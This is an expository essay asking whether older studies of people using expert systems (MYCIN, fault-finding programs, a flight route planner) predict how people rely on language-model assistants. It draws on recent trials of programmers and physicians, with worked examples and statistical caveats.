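# Whether expert-system user studies predict human reliance on language-model assistants

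## Expert systems, language-model assistants and what it means to predict reliance

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in one narrow field using knowledge its builders wrote down, usually as if-then rules. Researchers began building such programs in the 1960s for specialised tasks such as identifying organic molecules or choosing antibiotics. Between about 1985 and 1999, other researchers watched technicians, pilots, laboratory staff and physicians use them. Users often became passive, and they accepted bad advice in cases the program was not built for. Many did better when the program criticised their work than when it did the work for them.

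A language-model assistant is a conversational program built on a model trained on very large amounts of text, and it can answer questions in almost any field. Much like the technicians and pilots, its users must decide when to act on advice from a machine that is usually right. Whether the old studies predict what people do with the new programs depends on how alike the two technologies are and on what "predict" means.

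### How an expert system reached its advice

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the builders of the medical program MYCIN, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, and the inference engine decides which rule to try next. An invented program for houseplants could have just two rules:

- Rule 1: If the lower leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the roots are waterlogged.
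- Rule 2: If the roots are waterlogged and the pot has no drainage hole, then repot the plant.

MYCIN mostly reasoned backwards from a goal, and the plant program can do the same. Its goal is to find out whether the owner should repot. Rule 2 covers repotting, but one of its conditions is that the roots are waterlogged. Rule 1 can establish that from the state of the leaves and the soil. No rule draws conclusions about either, so the program asks the owner, who answers that the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet. The program then returns to rule 2, asks whether the pot has a drainage hole, and advises repotting when the owner answers that it doesn't.

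If the plant is a papyrus, which grows in marshes, and its leaves are yellow for some other reason, the program still gives the same advice. The owner may know that the plant likes wet soil, but the program has no question about this and no rule that could use the answer. Brittleness is a sharp drop in the quality of advice on cases the builders did not foresee.

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to advise physicians on blood infections and meningitis. In a sample consultation that William van Melle reproduces in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the program prompts the physician for the patient's name, sex and age, then for the site of the culture, the organism's stain and shape, and any burns or fever. The physician types short answers and can add a number to an answer to indicate doubt. MYCIN then lists the probable organisms and recommends gentamicin,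 119 mg every eight hours for ten days, a dose it calculated from body weight.

MYCIN gave every fact a "certainty factor" between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). When a rule had several conditions, the program took the lowest value among them and weakened the conclusion accordingly. A physician could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see the grounds for an earlier conclusion. Once the program finished, the physician accepted or overrode its recommendation.

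### Where a language-model assistant differs

MYCIN was designed for a narrow field. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but, as John McCarthy pointed out in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), not doctors, hospitals or death. Language-model assistants have no comparable boundary. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI claims that its flagship model can do tasks including filling in online forms, organising a calendar, analysing scientific data and building a website. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that models scored between 60 and 90% on evaluations in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning.

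The two technologies also differ in who controls the conversation. MYCIN could not understand freely written English, so, as McCarthy explained, it controlled the dialogue and had the physician type only single words or standard phrases. With an assistant, the user opens the conversation, decides which facts to mention, and can argue with the reply. This gives the user more freedom, but also more responsibility for supplying the relevant facts. MYCIN asked about burns when a rule needed the answer, whereas someone who describes a fever to an assistant may leave out a crucial fact. The assistant can ask follow-up questions, but it may not ask the right one.

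The wording of MYCIN's answers depended on its certainty factors. A rule with a factor of 0.4 gave "weakly suggestive evidence", 0.6 gave "suggestive evidence" and 0.9 gave "strongly suggestive evidence". A language-model assistant writes free prose, whose tone has no such fixed link to a number. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing can make an answer look expert, and how invented content appears in the same fluent language as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that even leading models still give confident but incorrect answers "at significant rates".

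Expert systems could be very good within their own fields, so language-model assistants compare less favorably on accuracy than one might expect. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave eight outside specialists ten difficult meningitis cases with ten prescriptions for each, concealing that one prescriber was a program. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. The team acknowledged that ten cases is a small test, but a physician could still learn from a figure like 65% roughly what to expect from MYCIN on meningitis.

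No single figure can describe an assistant's accuracy, because performance varies widely by task. Stanford HAI reports that a model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but also that the best model on a test of reading analog clocks scored 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people. Those data run only to about March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, but they are uneven too. *DAYJOB*, by the data vendor Surge AI, lists scores of 38.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 30.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 22.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Surge AI's own test of professional spreadsheet questions. These scores are far less impressive than an olympiad medal, but the problems are hard, and low scores on them do not mean that the same models fail at ordinary ones.

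Expert systems and language-model assistants also differ in where their errors occur, which probably matters more to a user than the average error rate. Expert systems failed mostly near the limits of their field. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before, and that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN gave no warning that the case was outside its competence, but the failure was at least repeatable, because the same answers triggered the same rules.

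An assistant can fail at a task in a field it mostly handles well, then succeed on the next attempt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models working as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They ran each task several times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. At 80% success the score falls to 0.36, and at 50% it is zero. This scoring makes sense for users, who can learn to avoid a task that always goes wrong but learn little from one that goes wrong now and then. Over 24 months of releases, the team found only small gains in reliability, while accuracy rose much faster. Their results concern agents more than conversation and predate the models of autumn 2026.

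### Reliance and joint performance

Reliance is whether a user accepts, changes or rejects advice, while trust is what the user feels. The two can differ, since a person in a hurry may act on advice from a source they half distrust. Ibrahim and colleagues draw the same distinction and observe that people also rely on machines to save time or effort.

Take someone sorting laundry who asks an assistant whether each garment can go in the washing machine.

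| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user accepts it | The shirt comes out clean (appropriate reliance) | The wool jumper shrinks (over-reliance) |
| The user rejects it | The user washes a sturdy shirt by hand for nothing (under-reliance) | The user washes the jumper by hand and saves it (appropriate reliance) |

Joint performance is how well the user and the program do together, compared with either alone. Suppose that, of 100 garments, the user alone would judge 70 correctly and the assistant alone would judge 80 correctly. The user rejects half of the assistant's wrong advice and a tenth of its right advice. The user then keeps 72 of the 80 right answers and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so together they judge 82 garments correctly, more than either would alone.

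Replace the assistant with a better one that judges 90 correctly, and leave the user's habits exactly as they were. Now 81 right answers survive and the user catches 5 errors, for a total of 86. The pair does better than before, but worse than the assistant alone. In general, a user improves on the machine in yes-or-no questions like these only when the errors they catch outnumber the right answers they throw away, and a more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to catch. (All of these numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such case.)

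Some people who accept a wrong answer would have made the same mistake unaided, so a raw count of over-reliance overstates the effect of the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on GenAI* (2024), a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes a measure that addresses this problem: how often users whose first answer was right stick to it against wrong advice. The synthesis also discusses the objection that if a machine is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure human 60%, accepting the machine's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Over-reliance as defined in the table therefore describes what happened, and does not by itself show that the user was careless. The table also has no cell for a partly right answer, which an assistant can easily produce.

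### What David Woods expected in 1985

MYCIN's developers knew that good advice was not enough, but *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by the MYCIN group, acknowledged that "essentially no expert systems" had been formally assessed for acceptability to their intended users. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, a researcher at the Westinghouse Research and Development Center in Pittsburgh, addressed this neglect of users. He imagined a computer consultant designed to reach the right answer on its own, with the user's role worked out afterwards, and asked how this would affect the user.

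Designers of expert systems usually leave the user to supply the machine with data and carry out its decisions. Woods described this as using the person as an interface between the machine and its environment. He found one proposal that let physicians enter facts they considered important, even if the program never used them, only to make its conclusions easier to accept. He thought users would likely become passive, supplying what the program asks for and carrying out what it recommends without forming their own view of the problem.

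The user also has to filter out the machine's wrong answers, and Woods doubted that people would be good at it. He said filtering depends both on how well a person can tell right solutions from wrong ones and on how much evidence the person demands before accepting any solution. A user who demands more evidence rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. Users can reject more wrong answers and accept more right ones only by getting better at telling them apart. A user could solve the whole problem independently and compare results, but then the machine has saved no work.

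A third worry concerned responsibility. The user answers for the outcome and formally has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject a finished solution. Woods therefore expected that some users would reject everything and others would never dare to reject anything. Since blanket rejection and blanket acceptance would both confirm this prediction, it is testable only if it specifies which users will respond in which way, and under what penalties.

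Woods also asked whether people who stop solving problems would keep the skill they need to judge solutions. If they lose it, their filtering gets worse over time. He concluded from all this that the human and machine together would probably do no better than the machine alone, and might do worse. He illustrated this with an example borrowed from integrated-circuit design, in which a program lays out the whole circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who must finish the job doesn't know why the program placed anything where it did, and has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

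These claims rested more on reasoning about design than on findings. Woods called his consultant hypothetical and left readers to judge how closely it resembled real systems. He drew on some evidence from automated steel mills, from decision aids that used no artificial intelligence, and from studies of human computer advisers, in which clients did badly if the adviser controlled the conversation. But he wrote that "very little is known" about what affects human performance in filtering. He preferred a machine that informs the user's own problem-solving. In one version, called critiquing, the user does the work and the program comments on errors and omissions. Most of the experiments that could test his claims came later.

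Some of the claims apply to assistants better than others. Filtering out wrong answers seems no easier when they are fluent and scattered, and the question about skill remains. The claim about data-gathering assumed that the machine controlled the dialogue and could not act, and neither is true of an assistant that takes free-form questions and can fill in the forms itself. The bind over responsibility is also a little less severe, because a user can edit an answer or ask for another.

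### Four ways an old study can predict a new one

There are four questions to ask about whether an older finding carries over, and they can have different answers. The first is whether the effect has the same direction, for instance whether advice from the program still leads people into errors they would otherwise avoid. The second is whether the effect is as large. Size carries over poorly, because the share of errors people accept depends on how hard the cases are and how often the advice is wrong. The third is whether the effect has the same cause, since two studies may find the same effect for different reasons. The fourth is whether the remedy that worked then works now.

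In the laundry example, a study of the first assistant would find that users do two points better than the assistant, while a study of the second would find that they do four points worse. Users behave the same way in both studies, catching half the errors and discarding a tenth of the right answers. Predicting the second result correctly therefore requires these two rates from the first study, not just its headline result.

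A remedy for over-reliance on expert systems can fail with language-model assistants even if the problem persists. Explanation is a plausible example. When a physician typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the actual rule it was applying, which the physician could check against medical knowledge. An assistant's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may be as wrong as the answer it supports. Passi and colleagues, drawing on studies of models from 2024 and earlier, warned that every kind of explanation they reviewed could increase over-reliance. It is also possible for one remedy to work with both technologies for different reasons. Having users commit to an answer before they see the machine's might help expert-system users who had stopped thinking about the problem, and assistant users who had abandoned a correct view after reading a well-written answer.

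## Passive and active users: technicians with a fault-finding program, patients and programmers with chatbots

Woods argued in 1985 that a machine built to solve the whole problem would make its user passive, but he had little evidence from people at work. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) gathered some in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, a study of technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program told the technician what to inspect or measure, the technician reported the result, and the program chose the next test until it reached a diagnosis.

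A technician using a fault-finding program still has to do a lot of thinking, as this invented example shows. A coffee machine will not heat, and the program tells the technician to measure the voltage at the heater. The heater has two pairs of terminals, and the instruction doesn't specify which to use. The technician picks the wrong pair and reports zero, so the program concludes that no power is reaching the heater and recommends a new power supply. A lamp wired across the heater is glowing, which means that power is getting through, but the program has no question about the lamp. The technician will replace the power supply unless they have been thinking about the fault all along, and so notice the lamp, suspect the measurement and take it again.

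Roth and colleagues found that technicians in real sessions met faults the program could not handle, unusual conditions, instructions too vague to follow as written, and errors that they then had to undo. Technicians had to know the equipment well to resolve these problems, even though the program's designers had treated them mainly as data gatherers. Those who formed their own view of the fault and steered the session accordingly did better than those who only followed the program's instructions.

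This doesn't quite settle whether being active helped. Technicians who know a machine well are probably more inclined to question a program, and they would also do better than other technicians if none of them had one. If their knowledge explains the whole difference, telling a less knowledgeable technician to be more active would achieve little.

Woods (1994), in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, later described systems that automate mental work as often "strong, silent and non-directable", meaning that they do a great deal, show little of what they are doing, and are hard to steer. He also wrote that people given clumsy technology are not passive by nature, and constantly adapt both the tools and their own habits. On this view, the technicians were passive more because of the role the program gave them than because of their temperament. A language-model assistant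 also does a great deal, but it is seldom silent, and a user can redirect it with a sentence. If the older systems' rigidity were the only cause of passive use, passive use should have largely disappeared by now.

### What a patient does not think to mention

Medical questions are useful for studying how people use chatbots, because the person asking often doesn't know which facts matter. They are also common. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports that 43 million patients in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month.

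Suppose someone asks an assistant about a dry cough that won't go away. They mention that they don't smoke and that they had a cold last month. They don't mention the blood-pressure tablets they started in the spring, because they don't realise that some of these drugs cause a dry cough. An expert system with a rule about medicines would have asked. The coffee-machine technician's program also lacked a fact that its user had, but for a different reason. The technician could see the lamp and might well have known what it meant, but the program's builders had provided nowhere to enter it.

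A little arithmetic shows how quickly such omissions add up. Say that a correct answer depends on three facts, and that the assistant answers correctly 95% of the time when it has all of them. If the person mentions each fact with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, then all three reach the assistant only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Leaving aside lucky guesses, the person gets a correct answer in about 49% of cases. A tester who types in the complete case would report 95% for the very same assistant. (These numbers are invented, and real omissions are probably not independent, since someone who leaves out one fact may well leave out others.)

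The person can also miss information in the reply. The assistant may list the tablets as one of five possible causes, and the person may settle on the cold because they already suspected it. The right answer would then appear in the transcript without the person having recognized it. So a low score for people using an assistant can reflect omissions in the question, errors by the model or a misreading of the reply, and each needs a different fix.

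The assistant could reduce omissions by asking more questions. If follow-up questions recover half of the missing facts in the example, the assistant receives each fact 90% of the time and all three about 73% of the time. The share of correct answers then rises from 49% to about 69%, with no change in the assistant's medical knowledge.

It depends on asking the right questions, however, and there is some reason to doubt that models learn this as readily as they learn medical facts. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* argues that much of the knowledge supervising clinicians pass on to trainees is not recorded digitally, including parts of history-taking, the questioning that draws out the relevant facts. Training text would therefore contain plenty of finished diagnoses but less of the skill that produced them. This argument is about training data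 and does not measure how well current assistants ask questions. Developers can also train a model on conversations made for the purpose.

The same work suggests that patients with limited health literacy or little formal education may get systematically worse advice from chatbots. This would be expected if the quality of an answer depends on how well the patient frames the question. But the work examines only the models' answers, so it can't show how often patients act on bad advice.

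### Programmers who delegate and programmers who ask

Programmers with a coding assistant resemble the technicians more than patients do, because programmers have some expertise and can do the job without the machine. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what happens when such people use an assistant to do something unfamiliar. The trial measured learning, which the fault-finding study had not set out to measure.

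According to Anthropic, the AI company that published an account of the trial, the team recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, and none knew Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming (writing programs that do other work while waiting for something slow, such as a download). After a ten-minute warm-up, each engineer had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could see their code and produce the correct solution at any time, and the other group had no AI. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without assistance. The engineers knew about the quiz in advance, but the team also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

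The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. That gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01) is large for half an hour's work. It was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and diagnose an error in code. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). The saving was small partly because several people spent up to 11 minutes composing as many as 15 queries.

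Engineers without the assistant made more errors, including errors about the Trio concepts that the quiz covered. The researchers suspect that these engineers learned to debug by fixing those errors. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the trial varied access to the assistant rather than the number of errors people encountered.

The team also watched screen recordings of the people with the assistant and sorted them into six patterns of use.

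| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegated the whole task | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then delegated everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
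| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69% and the twelve in the last three about 33%, weighted by group size. So half of the people with the assistant scored about as well as those who coded by hand, and the other half scored far worse.

The trial doesn't show that asking the assistant for explanations prevents lower quiz scores. The researchers randomly assigned people to have the assistant or not, which allows a causal conclusion about access to it, but they didn't assign anyone a pattern of use. An engineer who is curious, or who already partly understands asynchronous programming, may be more likely both to ask about concepts and to do well on the quiz. Anthropic accordingly claims no causal link between the patterns and the scores.

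The comparison with the hand-coders is also misleading because the researchers counted a pattern as high-scoring if its average was at least 65%, which guaranteed a gap between the top and bottom halves of the table. It would be fairer to compare the top three rows with the better-scoring half of the hand-coding group. The most striking figure in the table, 86%, comes from two people. To find out whether asking questions helps, someone would have to randomly assign engineers to do it.

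The last row still helps clarify what "passive" means. The people who had the assistant debug their code asked more questions than the delegators and took the longest of anyone. But they relied on the assistant to solve the problem rather than to clear up their own understanding, and they had the lowest scores. So a user can be passive throughout a long conversation with many questions, and counting messages would be a poor way to detect it.

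The delegators had little reason to think anything was wrong, because they finished first and met few or no errors. They resembled a technician following the fault-finding program through a case it handles well, where being passive saves effort and does no harm. But Roth and colleagues also watched what happened when the program went off course. In the Trio task the assistant could always supply working code, so the trial could not show how the delegators would have coped with a bad answer. Their debugging scores on the quiz suggest that they would have struggled, but this is only indirect evidence.

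### Learning over months and years

The study provides very little evidence about skill over a career, because participants spent only half an hour with a new library and took the quiz minutes later. Anthropic's account does not settle whether such scores predict long-term skill. People who coded by hand may forget most of what they learned, and people who used the assistant may catch up on their next project.

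Reports from working programmers are consistent with the trial. Those surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) read documentation less often when they use AI, and the survey's interpretation is that they learn fewer new languages or learn them more superficially. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, most participants said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. One of them still valued having "a tutor that's there for you".

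The interviews also show a change that would not appear in a laboratory task. In 12 of 13 accounts, junior developers no longer had to ask about syntax, libraries or how to implement something, because the assistant had already answered. They still asked senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and architecture. This may be a good use of senior colleagues' time, but it could also mean that nobody notices when a junior developer has misunderstood something basic.

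These are self-reports, and people can't easily judge what they would have learned under other conditions. Some of the lost learning also arguably doesn't matter. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* describes engineers who are getting better at designing software and directing AI agents instead of learning new technologies, and notes that nobody knows whether some traditional skills, such as breaking a problem into parts, are important for directing an AI. If they aren't, a low score on a Trio quiz could matter as little as a low score in mental arithmetic does now that people have calculators. This argument is weakest for debugging, because somebody who accepts the assistant's code still has to notice when it is wrong.

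Larger samples alone would not resolve this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not at the scale at which people now use AI, and that usage records cover that scale but don't measure learning. For example, an earlier Anthropic analysis of conversations with its Claude assistant found that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%, while the trial found a saving of two minutes. Both results can be true, because the earlier analysis looked at tasks for which people already had the skills, and the Trio engineers were learning. A company that looked only at the first result would see output rise for as long as its existing staff remained.

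This also limits the trial's value as evidence about Woods's worry over lost skill, because the Trio engineers never had the skill. Losing a skill and never learning it could both leave a workforce that can't check the machine, but an experienced engineer who delegates for a year may keep far more skill than a junior one would have gained.

### How far the passive-use finding carries over

The direction of the 1987 finding partly carries over to language-model assistants. Some people hand the problem over to the assistant, and access to an assistant reduced what engineers learned. The Trio trial could not test the older and more serious claim, that passive users do worse once the program goes wrong, because it had no task in which the assistant failed.

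The size of the effect doesn't carry over usefully from one study to the other. Roth and colleagues looked at how technicians fared with faulty equipment, while Shen and Tamkin scored a quiz, and there is no way to convert between the two measures. Even the 17-point gap in quiz scores is specific to mostly junior engineers who were using a new library and had been told to be quick. Someone using an agent that completes longer jobs unattended could be more passive than anyone in the trial, and might learn even less.

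Passivity among chatbot users mostly has a different cause. The fault-finding program was designed with the technician as its assistant, so being active meant working against the design. The Trio engineers could use their assistant however they liked, and half of them came to rely on it to write or repair their code. Time pressure probably played a part, as did the fact that delegating worked. Patients who leave out a crucial fact are not passive in either sense, because they lead the conversation, but they don't know what it needs to cover.

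The remedies therefore differ too. For technicians, Woods wanted a machine that informs the user's own problem-solving, and the seven engineers who asked only about concepts used their assistant in much that way. They scored 65% and finished in 22 minutes, compared with an average of about 25 for those who coded by hand. The remedy is promising for programmers, but it remains unproven until a trial assigns people to it. Some products already offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but a user in a hurry can leave them off. For patients, the same remedy could do harm, because a person who doesn't know which facts matter gains little from more control over the conversation. Patients would probably be better off with an assistant that takes back some control and asks about the tablets.

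## Accepting a bad suggestion: pilots with a route planner, physicians with faulty chatbot advice

The Trio trial left open how people respond to bad advice, which Layton, Smith and McCoy had tested on a small scale in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). They gave 30 airline pilots a program for finding routes around bad weather. The pilots worked on four cases, one of which the researchers chose because the program's suggestion was poor.

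### Three versions of a route planner

Crews often have to change route in flight because of storms, traffic or a medical emergency. The program displayed a map with the plane's position, the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead, and it calculated the time and fuel that each route would take. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. The team randomly assigned ten to each of three versions:

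- **Sketching:** The pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- **On request:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** The pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also proposed a route at the start, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain.

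The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the team could follow their reasoning as well as their choices.

Suggestions helped in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet with a line of thunderstorms across its path. The storm to the south looked smaller, but a southern route ran into headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind display. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for a route. The program always took the wind into account, so its suggestions were useful even to pilots who forgot to check the wind themselves.

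There was an early sign of trouble in Case 1, although nothing went wrong in it. All 30 pilots flew north of a storm, and 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took one that passed close to it. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, while six stayed further from the storm. To draw a route leg by leg, the sketchers had to zoom in on the point where they would turn south, so they saw how close the next leg came to the storm and began to ask what would happen if it moved. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

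Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable. They admitted they hadn't predicted the difference, because they had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast themselves.

### Why the program's advice was poor in Case 3

In Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, that uncertainty mattered a lot. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the plane could climb no higher than 33,000 feet. The pilot could go around them to the east or west.

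With its limits set to no turbulence and no rain, the program found an eastern route between two large, severe storms. The forecast map showed an open gap between them, but summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have grown together. Much like the houseplant program faced with a papyrus, the route planner was brittle. It treated the forecast as certain and could not represent the chance that the gap would close.

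The program could also propose a better, western route if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain. The poor suggestion therefore came partly from a default setting that sounds cautious.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored more than one kind of route in detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

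One pilot in ten against four in ten is weak evidence by itself. If the version made no difference, a gap at least this large between two groups of ten would appear about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p of about 0.30). Combining the two groups that could get a route from the computer gives 7 of 20 against 1 of 10, which is hardly more convincing (p of about 0.21). Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is accurate, but the claim about cause is too confident, since the ratio would have been very different if one or two pilots had chosen differently.

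The evidence from Case 1 is stronger. The difference in final routes is hard to attribute to chance (p < 0.004), and the pilots' spoken reasoning was consistent with it. The experiment therefore gives good grounds for believing that a ready-made route made pilots think less about uncertainty. It is plausible that this led some of them to make a bad choice in Case 3, but the evidence for that comes from a handful of people.

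Case 4 adds little evidence either way. The isolated storm left only a few sensible routes, and seven pilots with automatic suggestions took the northern one the computer proposed, compared with five in each of the other groups.

### Why "overreliance" was too shallow a label

Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out another kind of route in detail, a higher share than in any other group. Too much trust in the machine may therefore not explain what four pilots did.

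Several pilots made the same mistake. They saw the planner's eastern route, produced a western one for comparison, and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, so they rejected the western route. They had no other candidate, so they went back to the eastern route without considering whether the gap between the storms would stay open. One pilot who did this said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

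People make this mistake outside cockpits too. For example, an app might suggest a walk that crosses a stream on stepping stones. You look at an alternative, a woodland path, find that it is muddy, and choose the stepping stones without checking whether they are under water.

Layton and colleagues therefore called terms such as "overreliant" and "overtrusting" "rather shallow labels". Over-reliance is a fair description of what the four pilots did, in the sense that they accepted wrong advice, but it is not much use as an explanation to a designer, who needs to know at which step they went wrong. Telling the pilots to be more sceptical or to consider an alternative would have asked for something most of them were already doing.

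This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out deference altogether. A pilot who has half accepted the computer's suggestion may look at an alternative mainly to find a reason to reject that alternative, and thinking aloud may not reveal this. The count of nine probably also makes the automatic group look better than it should, because the computer had already drawn one route for them and they needed to produce only one more, whereas a sketcher had to draw two. The evidence does show that these pilots didn't blindly accept whatever the computer offered.

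Some pilots who sketched their own routes also chose badly. One chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion. He picked one leg at a time, each time moving away from the nearest storm, and never compared the whole eastern and western routes. Another planned a route so far around the storms to the east that he would have used 24% more fuel than on the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved.

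### What the 1997 paper added

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) combined results from 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Both groups did the same experiment. The dispatchers are a useful addition because planning routes is a larger part of their job. The pilots' results are apparently those from 1994, so only the dispatchers' results are new evidence.

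The paper's main claim is that a suggestion that appears early, while someone is still working out what the problem is, can affect how they see the situation as well as how they compare solutions. The usual safeguard against a brittle program is to have a person make the final decision, but that safeguard is weaker if the program has already influenced what the person thinks the problem is.

Smith et al. also distinguished several sources of brittleness. Designers may fail to foresee a situation, knowingly simplify the task to save time or money, misjudge how their system will behave, or make a mistake in building it. More testing can reveal a programming mistake, but it won't reveal a deliberate simplification if the tests make the same one. For example, a planner that ignores uncertainty in forecasts would look excellent if testers scored its routes against those same forecasts.

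Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, who later drew on this work for a military planning program, write in *Weasel* that the harm appeared smaller when people explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's solution. The 1997 team also proposed showing several solutions at once, or having the computer criticise a human plan, but did not test either idea.

### Physicians who received planted errors

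A language-model assistant can give a physician a finished diagnosis, much as a route planner can give a pilot a route. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described a randomised trial of what physicians do when that diagnosis is wrong. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it.

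The trial in the summer of 2025 included 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult conventional sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (using GPT-4o, a 2024 model). The recommendations were free of errors for 22 of the physicians, while for the other 22 the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

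Three graders, who didn't know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

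These averages understate the effect of bad advice, because half of the cases in the second group had no errors. If the physicians did equally well on those, they lost about 28 points on each of the other three. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who did consult it was nearer 40 points per case. Both figures depend on untested assumptions, but they suggest that the trial found a large effect.

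However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure harm. If physicians working alone would have scored 73% on these patients, the mix of good and bad advice did the second group no net harm, and the gap arose because good advice helped the first group. If they would have scored 85% alone, good advice didn't help the first group, and the whole gap was harm to the second. The score without AI would probably have been somewhere in between. The flight-planning experiment was better designed in this respect, because the sketchers received no suggestions.

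The trial is also limited because it used only six invented patients, and a physician with a real patient could order a test or ask a colleague. The scoring scheme described in the trial's registration (Akhtar et al., 2025) was designed to detect uncritical acceptance of errors, which makes the scores more sensitive to the effect than a general measure of good care would be. GPT-4o's age matters less than usual because the researchers supplied the errors, so the result depends more on how physicians read wrong advice than on how often this model gives it.

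### A counter-result with errors the model made itself

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, filled some of these gaps. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, a 2025 model, along with the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Any bad advice came from the model itself, because the researchers planted no errors.

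The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%). Physicians who had been wrong when the assistant was right switched to its answer at almost the same rate, 64.3%.

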